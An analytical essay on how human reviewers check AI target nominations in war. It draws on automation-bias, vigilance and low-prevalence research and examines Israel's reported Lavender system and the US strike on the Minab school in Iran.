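Of the experiments on scores and rankings, the fingerprint experiment is probably the closest to target review, because practising examiners reviewed a machine's suggestions as part of their job. Its results suggest that a ranked list of targets can bias reviewers even if the software hides every score. But fingerprint examiners have both prints in front of them and can check the machine's answer completely, which an analyst with a ranked list of names usually can't do.

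A target nomination also carries a label, since software that nominates a warehouse has already classified it as a target. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) measured how a label affects sensitivity and criterion. The study recruited 376 people and analysed answers from 343, who judged whether the two photographs in each of 12 pairs showed the same person. Some saw no label. Others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people" and were told that the label came from a computer or from a human. The labels were unrelated to the correct answers.

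The pairs labelled "same person" matter most for target review, because the machine has asserted a match, as it does in a nomination. That label made people less likely to reject both false and true matches. If any answer short of "same person" counts as a rejection, people rejected 75 per cent of false matches labelled "same person", 81 per cent of those with no label and 83 per cent of those labelled "different people". For true matches, the figures were 28, 30 and 34 per cent, in the same order.

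Howard and colleagues found that d' was 1.24 with that label and 1.38 with the opposite one, a difference that could be due to chance. The criterion clearly differed between the two labels. Participants apparently looked at the faces just as carefully but needed different amounts of evidence, which matches the results of the robot and word-puzzle experiments. The difference in criterion between a "same person" label and no label is less certain because the ranges of error overlap.

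A label from a human had almost the same effect as one from a computer, even though 18 per cent of participants said they didn't trust other people to identify someone and only 8 per cent said the same about computers. Telling people to ignore the label may not help. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people followed on-screen labels despite instructions to ignore them.

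An algorithm's decision influences people more when they can see less. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) compared judgements of faces with and without masks, and found that the algorithm's decision biased people more when masks covered the lower part of the face. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* also notes this finding. In targeting, snow, smoke or a bad camera angle can make the software less accurate and the reviewer more dependent on it at the same time.

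Radiologists in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), also saw a number from a supposed AI. It suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading how suspicious a mammogram looks. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the first ten of the 50 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The large falls in accuracy therefore came after ten correct suggestions.

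The least experienced readers were especially likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that they averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for the most experienced. Rating a harmless image as too suspicious is much like nominating a harmless building as a target. But a BI-RADS category is a diagnosis, and the readers did not see how confident the AI was in it. Dratsch suggested showing confidence levels as a safeguard, but the experiment did not test this.

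*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller 2025 study of brain scans, found a similar pattern. AI software marked harmless features of blood vessels as possible aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated such scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The study had only nine readers, so one unusual person could have changed these figures. Their task resembles checking a box that software has drawn on an image. The scan contained evidence that the mark was wrong, and the readers who knew how to interpret that evidence weren't swayed by the AI.

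Together, the experiments give stronger evidence that labels and rankings influence reviewers than that scores do. The exception is the income experiment, where high scores clearly made people follow the model more. That experiment stated each score as the number of times in ten that the model would be right, and gave people 20 practice cases in which to learn that this was true. Reviewers may therefore be influenced more by a score they understand and believe than by an abstract one, which would help them if the score is calibrated but mislead them otherwise.

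### What a threshold leaves on the list

Reviewers rarely see every case that the software has scored. A force usually sets a threshold, as Israel reportedly did with Lavender's scores for people, and only the cases above it become nominations. This filtering uses much of the information in the scores, which leaves less to help reviewers distinguish between the nominations.

The table uses the same system as before, which scored 500 nominations at 0.98, 300 at 0.90 and 200 at 0.70. The reviewer again has time to read 200 files and approves the rest unread.

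| Threshold | Nominations | Wrong ones | Correct targets left out | Errors caught, files chosen at random | Errors caught, lowest scores first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 16 | 48 |
| 0.80 | 800 | 40 | 140 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 10 | 410 | 3 | 3 |

Without a threshold, choosing files by score catches 32 more errors than choosing at random. The advantage falls to eight errors with a threshold of 0.80 and to none with a threshold of 0.95, because the remaining scores are all the same. Real scores would still vary a little above 0.95, but a reviewer couldn't safely treat 0.96 as more doubtful than 0.98 unless the system's calibration was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Few systems are likely to stay that accurate in a war.

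The higher threshold removes most of the errors in this example, but it also leaves out 410 correct targets. It can't screen out errors that don't affect the score. Suppose that an outdated database also makes one in 20 of the otherwise correct nominations wrong, whatever their score. The list above 0.95 then contains about 35 errors instead of ten, with about 25 of them caused by the database. A nomination marked 0.98 is right about 93 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold again would shorten the list but wouldn't reduce the proportion of database errors on it.

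A commander who wants more targets can lower the threshold, but the average error rate then understates how often the added nominations are wrong. Going from 0.95 to 0.80 raises the overall share of wrong nominations from 2 to 5 per cent, but 10 per cent of the added nominations are wrong. Removing the threshold adds another 200 nominations, of which 30 per cent are wrong.

Reviewers need to know when the confidence threshold changes. With a threshold of 0.95, there are 49 correct nominations for each wrong one, and with no threshold there are nine. Under the rule for the best criterion, reviewers should therefore reject nominations on evidence of a mistake less than a fifth as strong as they required before the threshold was removed. A reviewer who has spent months with the shorter list and doesn't know about the change will keep approving nominations that they should now reject.

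Selecting the highest-scoring results also selects the mistakes that look most like correct answers. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* explains that as a fingerprint database grows, a search is more likely to find a print from the wrong person that closely resembles the one from the crime scene. A larger database is also more likely to include the right person, but it makes the examiner's job harder.

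White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people cope with such lookalikes. Software used by the Australian passport office searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight closest faces. People then decided whether any of the eight was the applicant, who was present in half the lists. They saw the faces in random order, so the order did not reveal the software's ranking.

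Passport officers who used the software in their daily work were right on 48.1 per cent of the lists, and students and other untrained people on 47.6 per cent. The officers had an average of eight years in the job, and those with the most experience did no better. In an earlier experiment, where people had chosen the non-matching faces from a much smaller collection, participants were right on about 70 per cent of the lists. White and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the years between the photographs. But people also did badly when the applicant wasn't on the list, which suggests that the similarity of the faces the software chose also contributed.

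Seven specialist facial examiners did much better, at 69.1 per cent. They missed the applicant about as often as the others, but they picked the wrong face less often. Their criterion was not significantly different, so they seem to have had better sensitivity and not just more reluctance to choose. It isn't clear whether training, feedback from colleagues or natural ability made the difference, and the group was small.

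This study involved real users, real photographs and errors chosen by a machine, so it is good evidence about one part of target review, the difficulty of spotting errors that survive a machine's selection. It doesn't show how confidence scores affect reviewers, because no one in it was given a score. The officers could also compare the two faces side by side. When software nominates people from phone records, the equivalent of a lookalike is someone whose calls and movements closely resemble a fighter's, such as a taxi driver or a relative, and the file may contain nothing to tell the two apart.

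### Hiding the score from the reviewer

Forensic scientists have considered removing the score. In *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (2023), Gibb and Riemen describe a police fingerprint service that already hides names and other irrelevant details from its examiners. The service is also considering removing the score and shuffling the list, though Gibb and Riemen write that this needs more research. Stewart and Kukucka suggest the same for face recognition, or revealing the score only after the user has recorded a decision. They also suggest including faces of people who can't be guilty, such as someone who died before the crime, which would work much like seeded errors.

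If the score is hidden, a busy reviewer can't use it to find the 60 errors among the 200 lowest-scoring nominations. But software could use the score without showing it to the reviewer. It could give low-scoring nominations more time or a second reviewer, and mix them with others so that their order didn't reveal their scores. Reviewers might still guess from the time allowed that a case was doubtful. None of these experiments tested such an arrangement.

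Warnings about operating conditions might help reviewers when a confidence score can't. The NDIA slides describe a 2020 experiment by Okamura and Yamada, who gave people a cue only when their trust in a system clearly needed correcting. Every type of cue they tried improved trust calibration compared with no cue. A targeting system could similarly display a warning that an image was taken from almost directly overhead and that engineers had tested the software only on oblique views. In the Air Force test, that warning would have been more useful than the 90 per cent confidence figure.

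## Does detection fall over long shifts and when errors are rare?

A warning on the screen helps only if the reviewer notices it, and people find it hard to stay attentive for hours. During the Second World War, Royal Air Force radar operators began to miss submarines about 30 minutes into a watch and aircraft about 45 minutes in, according to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024). The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had RAF observers watch a clock-like dial for two hours. Its hand moved in regular steps, and they had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed more of these jumps after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes.

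*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed Mackworth's experiments. In those experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on the observers' performance reduced or removed the decline in detection. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect, so a military command probably can't solve the problem by reminding reviewers to pay attention.

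Psychologists still disagree about the cause. According to resource-depletion theories, which *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) describes as one of two main types, watching for a rare event is demanding and wears people out. According to underload theories, the task is so dull that people's minds wander. A study partly funded by the US Army, *mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024), supports a direct role for mind-wandering. A third possibility is that observers see signals as well as before but become less willing to report them. They may begin by expecting too many signals, find that they are rare and report fewer to match. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that supports this explanation.

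The effect of Mackworth's telephone call is hard to explain with depletion theories, because a conversation is hardly a rest, but the benefit of his half-hour break fits them well. Klein and Feltmate think that several causes operate at once, to different degrees in different tasks. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the question as open.

### Lost sensitivity, a higher criterion or a lapse

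For target review, it matters in practice why detection falls. Suppose the reviewer from the earlier worked example, who rejects 60 per cent of wrong nominations and 10 per cent of correct ones, rejects only 48 per cent of wrong ones late in the shift. The table gives three possible causes, assuming that during a lapse of attention the reviewer approves the file without taking it in.

| | Wrong nominations rejected | Correct nominations rejected |
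|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 60% | 10% |
| Lower sensitivity | 48% | 10% |
| Lapses on one file in five | 48% | 8% |
| Higher criterion | 48% | 6% |

The three cases have the same detection rate but different false-rejection rates. They also need different remedies. A tired reviewer who can no longer tell a barracks from a school needs rest. A reviewer who has come to believe that the machine is never wrong may be fully alert, but needs better information about how often it errs. A reviewer whose attention lapses needs shorter sessions or a task that keeps them busy.

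Researchers have disagreed about why detection declines over time since at least 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a higher criterion for reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity in a different task. Parasuraman later concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity usually fell, and in a much wider range of tasks than Parasuraman had proposed.

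Thomson and colleagues objected that many of these declines could be artefacts. People in vigilance experiments give very few false alarms. If they become less willing to respond, their detections fall, but their false alarms can't fall below zero, so their calculated sensitivity drops even if their actual sensitivity hasn't changed. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) calls this a major limitation of current research.

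To test the idea, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged creatures and mixed in names of other creatures to tempt them into false alarms. Klein and Feltmate report that sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers counted every word, but that only the change in criterion remained when they compared the four-legged creatures with just the other creatures. Other researchers have criticised the argument for ignoring much of the literature, and Klein and Feltmate think dismissing every loss of sensitivity goes too far.

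Newer experiments vary how obvious the signals are to help identify lapses, because someone who misses even the most obvious signal probably wasn't attending to it. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the first and last parts of a task in 99 young adults and found evidence of lower sensitivity, a higher criterion and more lapses. In an online replication, Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a higher criterion, but very little evidence of lower sensitivity.

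A reanalysis of data from 553 people, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, also points to changes in response criterion and lapses as the general causes. So does a preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*. Most of the decline in detection in these laboratory tasks therefore seems to occur even though people could still have recognised the signal.

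### Watching drone video

Few researchers have measured the decline in drone crews or imagery analysts at work, but two simulations come close to parts of the job. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had 131 people monitor several simulated drones for two hours with help from automation, keeping the mental demands deliberately low. Accuracy fell over time on the harder of two surveillance tasks, especially for people whose automation was less reliable. Participants also came to rely less on the automation for that task. Tired operators with an unreliable aid may therefore do more of the work themselves. However, the participants were identifying symbols, which is much simpler than judging what people in a street are doing.

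FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports that participants in a simulation of video surveillance with several cameras missed about 45 per cent of threats when only two appeared in two hours. The long watch and the rarity of threats could both have contributed. Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory supported the simulation.

These results apply most directly to people who follow a target on live video shortly before a strike. A child crossing a yard may be visible for five seconds, and an observer whose mind wanders during that time may not get another chance to see the child.

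### Does a queue of files work the same way?

A target file stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts vigilance experiments, which usually use signals that vanish, with medical screening, where screeners can study an image for as long as they like. According to Klein and Feltmate, Broadbent had concluded by 1971 that detection doesn't decline when signals stay in view.

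The largest study of a self-paced queue supports him. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed how 360 specialists in England read mammograms from more than a million women. The specialists chose their own pace and breaks, and took a median of 36 seconds per woman. Over as many as 200 consecutive cases, the researchers found no significant fall in the number of cancers detected. The share of women recalled for further tests dropped from 4.7 to 3.2 per cent, mostly because there were fewer false alarms. The specialists' ability to tell cancers from normal cases (d') did not decline, but they required stronger evidence before recalling a woman (a higher criterion). They also sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per case to 55.

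The specialists decided when to stop, so those who read long sessions might have been better or faster readers. To check this, the researchers compared sessions of the same length and found the same pattern. They also had data from a trial in which two specialists read each batch in opposite orders, so an unusual run of easy cases at the end can't explain the result.

The finding is still consistent with a small decline. The researchers estimate that every five further cases multiply the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998, with a plausible range of 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 100 cases, that compounds to a fall in the odds of about 4 per cent, with a range from an 11 per cent fall to a rise of nearly 2 per cent. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, detection fell by about 5 per cent over the first 100 cases, and false alarms fell by 19 per cent. The two countries' results may therefore be closer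 than they first appear.

The same rise in criterion might reduce detection more among target reviewers than it did among the English specialists. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the specialists were recalling so many women that a somewhat higher criterion excluded mostly those with minimal signs of cancer. But if the criterion of the reviewer in the worked example rose by 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the change that the false alarms in England imply, detection would fall from 60 to 52 per cent, while false rejections would fall from 10 to 7 per cent.

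The protection also depends on the reviewer controlling the pace. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study in which some airport screeners worked for 20 minutes at a time and others for up to 60, with breaks when they wanted them. Both groups detected the same share of simulated threats, but detection tended to decline over time when bags came quickly. An analyst who has to clear each file before an aircraft reaches its turning point can't set the pace, even if the files are in a queue, so the vigilance experiments become more relevant.

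### When errors are rare

For reviewers who work at their own pace, the rarity of errors is a bigger problem than fatigue. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). In a later experiment, people searched simulated baggage for guns and knives. They missed about 20 per cent of the weapons when half the bags held one and about 40 per cent of the same weapons when one bag in 50 did, Wolfe writes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*.

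Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, when about 1 per cent of the clinic's cases showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single sitting, where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent in the sitting. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the sitting.

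Another difference was that the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a test. But they should have been at least as motivated when they thought they were reading real patients' scans, so motivation is an unlikely explanation. The false alarm rate was 20 per cent in the clinic and 27 per cent in the laboratory, which suggests a higher criterion in the clinic, although this difference could be due to chance.

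Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a similar result with newly trained airport screeners, who looked at five sets of X-rayed bags. Banned objects were common only in the fourth set. The screeners detected them better there, and the improvement carried over to the fifth set, where banned objects were rare again.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher, a very large difference, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, didn't reliably change. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and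 fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

Most of the pooled experiments used targets that appeared in 2 to 5 per cent of cases. If one nomination in ten is wrong, rarity should impair reviewers' detection less, but the analysis suggests that most of the effect would remain. Each percentage point of difference in prevalence changed the effect by about 0.05 standard deviations, so going from 2 to 10 per cent would reduce it by only about 0.4.

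Reviewers' growing reluctance to flag errors is partly sensible, because the best threshold for flagging one rises as errors become rarer. But this reluctance seems to develop without anyone weighing missed errors against false alarms.

A particular kind of error can be very rare even when errors in general are not. In the game *Airport Scanner*, 30 of the 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 27 per cent of these, compared with 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time. A reviewer may reject mislabelled vehicles every day but see a barracks that has become a school only once in a thousand files. Catching many vehicle errors won't necessarily make the reviewer better at noticing the school.

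Laboratory figures may exaggerate how much rarity affects target reviewers, because reviewers seldom get feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect of rarity was much larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right. When targets in an experiment are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. In some experiments without feedback, people even began to count more borderline cases as targets when clear ones became scarce. Reviewers might still learn to expect few errors if the system has a reputation for accuracy.

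### Rare errors and AI assistance

Most research on AI and rare targets concerns software that helps people find something, such as cancer. *The message matters* (2024) found that the wording of a computer's recommendation changed how well people detected rare cancers. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (2024) discusses earlier work in which people relied too much on a computer's marks, particularly if they saw the marks first. Seeing the suggestion first has the same effect with other AI suggestions.

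In target review, though, reviewers must detect the machine's own rare mistakes. A closer comparison is how often people overrule an AI that has marked something harmless. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a second human reader corrected the AI's false marks in 63 per cent of cases for large benign calcium deposits, 46 per cent for small ones and 21 per cent for benign masses.

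These errors were common. About 72 per cent of the lesions that the AI marked were false positives, yet the reader left more than half of the errors in these three groups uncorrected. If the low-prevalence effect also applies to checking a machine's answers, readers would probably correct an even smaller share when nearly all the marks were right. The reader's ability to interpret each kind of lesion clearly mattered too, since the correction rate varied threefold between kinds.

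### What improves detection?

Breaks help with continuous watching. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection. The case for compulsory breaks is weaker when people work through a queue at their own pace. European rules limit continuous baggage screening to about 20 minutes, but in the study that compared this limit with sessions of up to 60 minutes, the shorter sessions did not improve detection. Of the studies cited here, that one also comes closest to testing rotation, in which people swap tasks at fixed intervals.

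In the English mammography study, a break mostly brought the specialists' criterion for recall back down, so they recalled more women just afterward. A target reviewer might likewise reject more nominations after a break, both wrong and correct ones. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting specialists choose their own breaks. That advice is better suited to reviewers who control their own pace than to a video operator or an analyst working to a strike deadline.

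The effect of rarity is much harder to counter. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that raised detection was giving people short bursts in which targets were common, with feedback on each answer, and it also raised false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists more failures. Showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at didn't help, and recording them on video improved detection overall but didn't reduce the effect of rarity.

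The effect disappeared when Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item most like the target in every image, whether or not a target was present. But it returned when Gillies and Kosovicheva had people pick an item and then say whether it was a target. A force could similarly require reviewers to name the weakest point in every file, but they would still have to decide whether it justified rejecting the nomination.

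The weapon images that airports insert into baggage scans work much like the short bursts. In this method, called threat image projection, screeners learn afterwards that the threat was fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require it, and warn that visible artefacts and implausible scenes could make it less effective.

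Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10 per cent of the 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with known targets and feedback made students better at finding the Ts in the ordinary trials, whether the extra trials came in a block or were scattered among the others. They also searched about 8 per cent longer before deciding that no T was present.

The researchers attribute the improvement to better sensitivity, because false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. But with so few false alarms, a lower criterion is hard to rule out, for the reason Thomson and colleagues gave. In a later eye-tracking experiment, though, the extra trials drew people's gaze towards items resembling the inserted targets, and the criterion did not change.

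The benefit depended on what the researchers inserted. When students looked for both Ts and Os, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the extra trials. Seeded errors in target review might therefore help reviewers catch only the kinds of error that are seeded. For example, seeding mislabelled buses would do little to help a reviewer notice that a phone has changed hands. The extra trials seemed to work by changing people's sense of how common targets were, not through feedback alone.

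*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double screening as mixed and note its cost. False feedback that exaggerates how many targets people have missed can also lower their criterion, but a command that lied to its reviewers about their errors would have trouble keeping their trust.

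Seeding enough errors to change reviewers' expectations would also take a lot of time. Suppose 20 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. Raising the share of wrong ones to 10 per cent takes 89 seeded errors, or about 30 hours of review at 20 minutes each. Raising it to half, as in the bursts, takes 960 and nearly doubles the work. A short burst at the start of a shift would take less time, but its effect might wear off, and the screeners' improvement covered only one further set of bags.

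### How many analysts would it take?

Suppose a system makes 1,000 nominations in a day, about as many targets as the United States reportedly struck on the first day of its campaign against Iran. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them takes about 333 analyst-hours, or 28 twelve-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, the time Israeli reviewers reportedly spent on some of Lavender's nominations, it takes 5.6 hours, about half a shift for one person. The last column of the table is a rough judgement of what a competent analyst could do with the material already to hand.

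| Time per nomination | Analyst-hours | Twelve-hour shifts | What the reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 | Whether the label fits one clear image, and the image's date if the screen shows it |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 7 | An older image beside the current one, and the age and origin of the database entry |
| 20 minutes | 333 | 28 | The coordinates against a second source, a separate register of schools and clinics, and part of a translated call |

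In 20 seconds, a reviewer can read the name and score of a person whom software has ranked from phone records, and perhaps a line or two of the file. By comparison, English specialists spend a median of 36 seconds on mammograms, which contain most of the evidence they need in a format they have seen thousands of times.

Even 20 minutes is too short for some checks. The reviewer can't watch a house long enough to learn who sleeps there, and under US rules another intelligence agency may take up to 48 hours to answer an expedited vetting request.

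Twenty-eight shifts is also a minimum. The force needs 34 if analysts spend ten of their twelve hours reviewing, and 67 if two people also check every file independently. Slower checking also means each reviewer encounters errors less often. An analyst who spends 20 minutes on each file gets through 36 in twelve hours. If 2 per cent of nominations are wrong, that analyst sees fewer than one wrong nomination per shift on average.

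Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on which errors it exposes. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong, and that 20 of these errors are visible at a glance, 50 need a second source and 30 are undetectable with anything available to the reviewer. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the detectable errors stops 16 in the quick check and 56 in the long one. The long check therefore takes about 328 more hours to stop 40 more errors, or roughly eight hours for each. With only three analysts on duty, the force could give about 100 nominations the long check, and would have to approve the other 900 after a quick check or hold them back.

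## What do Gaza, Minab and earlier incidents show about review in war?

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of target review in Gaza. The officers described Lavender, a system that scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, a later +972 article that draws on these accounts, reports that officers admitted spending only 20 seconds on approving a strike, although they knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and that many checked only that the target was a man.

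Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracked the people on the list so that the military could strike them at home, often with their families. Testimony about the Gospel, which nominates buildings, is less detailed, and nobody has published an error rate for the system.

### What a 20-second check could catch

The 10 per cent figure is Lavender's error rate before any officer reviewed its nominations. According to the original investigation, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred nominations and judged about 90 per cent correct. The military then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name.

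If the sample contained 300 names, the true error rate could plausibly have been from 7 to 14 per cent. The definition of a correct answer matters more than this sampling uncertainty. The staff checked whether each person was affiliated with Hamas, a category that the magazine's sources said the military used loosely. Under a stricter definition, more of the names would have counted as errors.

The sample also shows that Israeli analysts could find many of these errors when they looked. Lavender's mistakes reportedly included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that had once been a militant's. Most of these people could easily have been men, in which case checking the target's sex would not have saved them. If a fifth of the people wrongly nominated were women, the check would have caught at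 most 20 per cent of the errors. It would have rejected almost no correct nominations, because the armed groups' fighters are men.

One officer said he checked dozens of targets a day, at 20 seconds each, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. Sixty such checks take only 20 minutes. The officers had other work, but this suggests the checks were short partly because their commanders didn't ask for longer ones.

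The Israeli military disputes much of this. It replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that its systems only help analysts cross-reference intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Both sides could be right on the last point, since officers don't always follow directives. The six officers are anonymous. Figures on how often analysts rejected a name would help settle the question, but the military has not published any.

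The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that senior commanders in the military had argued about the quality of AI-produced intelligence and whether the AI's recommendations got enough scrutiny. Two former senior officers said an internal audit had found that some software for processing Arabic got important slang wrong. A reviewer who read only the software's version of a phone call couldn't have noticed such a mistake. The military told the newspaper that its tools had made targeting more accurate and that an officer had to approve every recommendation, though an officer can do so in 20 seconds.

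### Wrong names and permitted deaths

Several experts interviewed by +972 Magazine blame the people who set the rules more than the software or the officers who used it. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, called the technology problematic but said that how the military used it came down to "human decisions". The magazine's sources said that commanders had relaxed the criteria for killing someone at home and raised the number of civilians a strike was allowed to kill, in some cases to hundreds for one senior militant. The limit for a junior militant was 15 or 20, according to the original investigation.

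A simple example shows how much these limits matter. Suppose a force strikes 1,000 people at home, 100 of them civilians whom the software has wrongly named, and each strike also kills five bystanders. The strikes would kill 5,100 civilians. Perfect review would cancel the 100 wrong strikes and spare 600 of those civilians, or 12 per cent. A rule that halved the bystanders killed per strike would spare 2,500, or 49 per cent, even if reviewers caught none of the errors.

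Automation bias isn't needed to explain the officers' behaviour either. A commander who knows that one name in ten is wrong and orders officers to use the list anyway may have an accurate view of the machine. If the only alternative were to reject every name, approving them all would be the better choice as long as killing a wrongly named person was less than nine times as bad as sparing a militant. Most people would find that ratio shocking once the bystanders are included. But accepting it is a judgement about what civilian lives are worth, and training officers to distrust software wouldn't change that judgement. Commanders could also have had officers check the names for longer.

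Some officers may have trusted Lavender too much as well. One told the magazine that he had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His view could be reasonable, since grief can impair judgement, but *Black Box Warfare* found the opposite preference among Israeli personnel, who favoured human sources. Such remarks don't show how often officers approved a name despite having evidence that it was wrong.

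### The strike on Minab

A UN fact-finding mission found that two cruise missiles from a US airstrike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The mission rejected the possibility that the school was hit accidentally during an attack on the military facility next door (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). The missiles seem to have hit the building that planners had chosen, so the failure was in target review rather than aim. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) adds that the investigators considered US forces reckless.

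Counts of the dead differ. Airwars has identified 157 people killed, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. They were 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168. The UN mission also reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, but this may well be Airwars' count, because Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, attributes the UN figure to independent investigators. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) uses the Minab prosecutor's figures of 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren.

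Higher death tolls have weaker support. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) gives the Iranian authorities' total of 168. It also cites an early official statement that at least 110 schoolchildren died, 66 boys and 54 girls, though those two figures add up to 120. According to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers dead, apparently using the overall total as the number of children. A letter from 25 US senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), gives a toll of at least 175.

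### How the school stayed on the list

The school stood inside the walled compound of a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of it. According to Common Dreams' summary of CNN's reporting, satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. The US target database still listed the building as a naval facility.

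An analyst noticed the change in 2019, seven years before the strike, and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, that tool had no link to the official target database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late. A US official told Associated Press that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

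Reviewers looked at the site several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the entry. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, complained to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". The reviewers may all have relied on the same wrong entry.

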